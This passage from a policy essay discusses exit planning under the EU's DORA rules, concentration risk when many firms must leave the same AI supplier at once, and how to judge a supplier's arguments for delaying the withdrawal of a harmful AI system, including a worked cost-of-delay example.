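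The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, already requires something similar of banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms. When an outside technology supplier supports one of a firm's critical or important functions, the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business or harming the service to its clients. It must identify alternatives, which may include doing the work itself, and test and review the plan regularly. An AI model that a bank rents for such a function would normally fall under these rules.

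Exit plans work well when one firm leaves one supplier. They work less well when every firm has to leave the same supplier in the same week, because the plans may all name the same rival, which may have enough spare capacity for any one firm but not for all of them. DORA requires firms to consider the risks of concentrating on one supplier, but only supervisors who see all the plans can add up the demand. Comparing that total with the spare capacity in the table above would be a simple check.

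The rules also cover only finance. Hospitals, power companies and local governments may have similar dependencies without the same duty to plan. A plan to take work back in-house will work only if staff can still do it, so a review ought to count the people who have recently done the work without AI, not just those whose job titles suggest they could.

### When fear of a cascade becomes an excuse

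Anyone who wants to keep a harmful AI system running can use the risk of cascades to argue against withdrawing it. A supplier's claim that withdrawal would cause chaos may be true, because the supplier encouraged people to depend on the system. If regulators accept such claims without question, a system becomes harder to remove the more deeply it spreads, whatever harm it does.

Withdrawal should be delayed only if the delay reduces total harm. Suppose a system does 10 units of harm a year, and withdrawing it today would do 30. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if preparation in that year reduces the harm from withdrawal by more than 10. If new staff and a tested substitute would reduce it to 12, waiting prevents 18 units of harm and allows 10. If nobody prepares and dependence deepens, so that withdrawal would do 35, waiting adds 15 units of harm. Likewise, clearing the cordgrass slowly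 made sense only if the native marsh was growing back.

Anyone asking for a delay should therefore have to say whom withdrawal would harm, what the system does for them, what will replace it and by what date. Someone other than the supplier should check the answers, much as a government-ordered review did after the failed baiting on Macquarie Island.

Regulators can also withdraw only part of a service. California's order to Waymo dealt with the danger on freeways and left the company's city service running.
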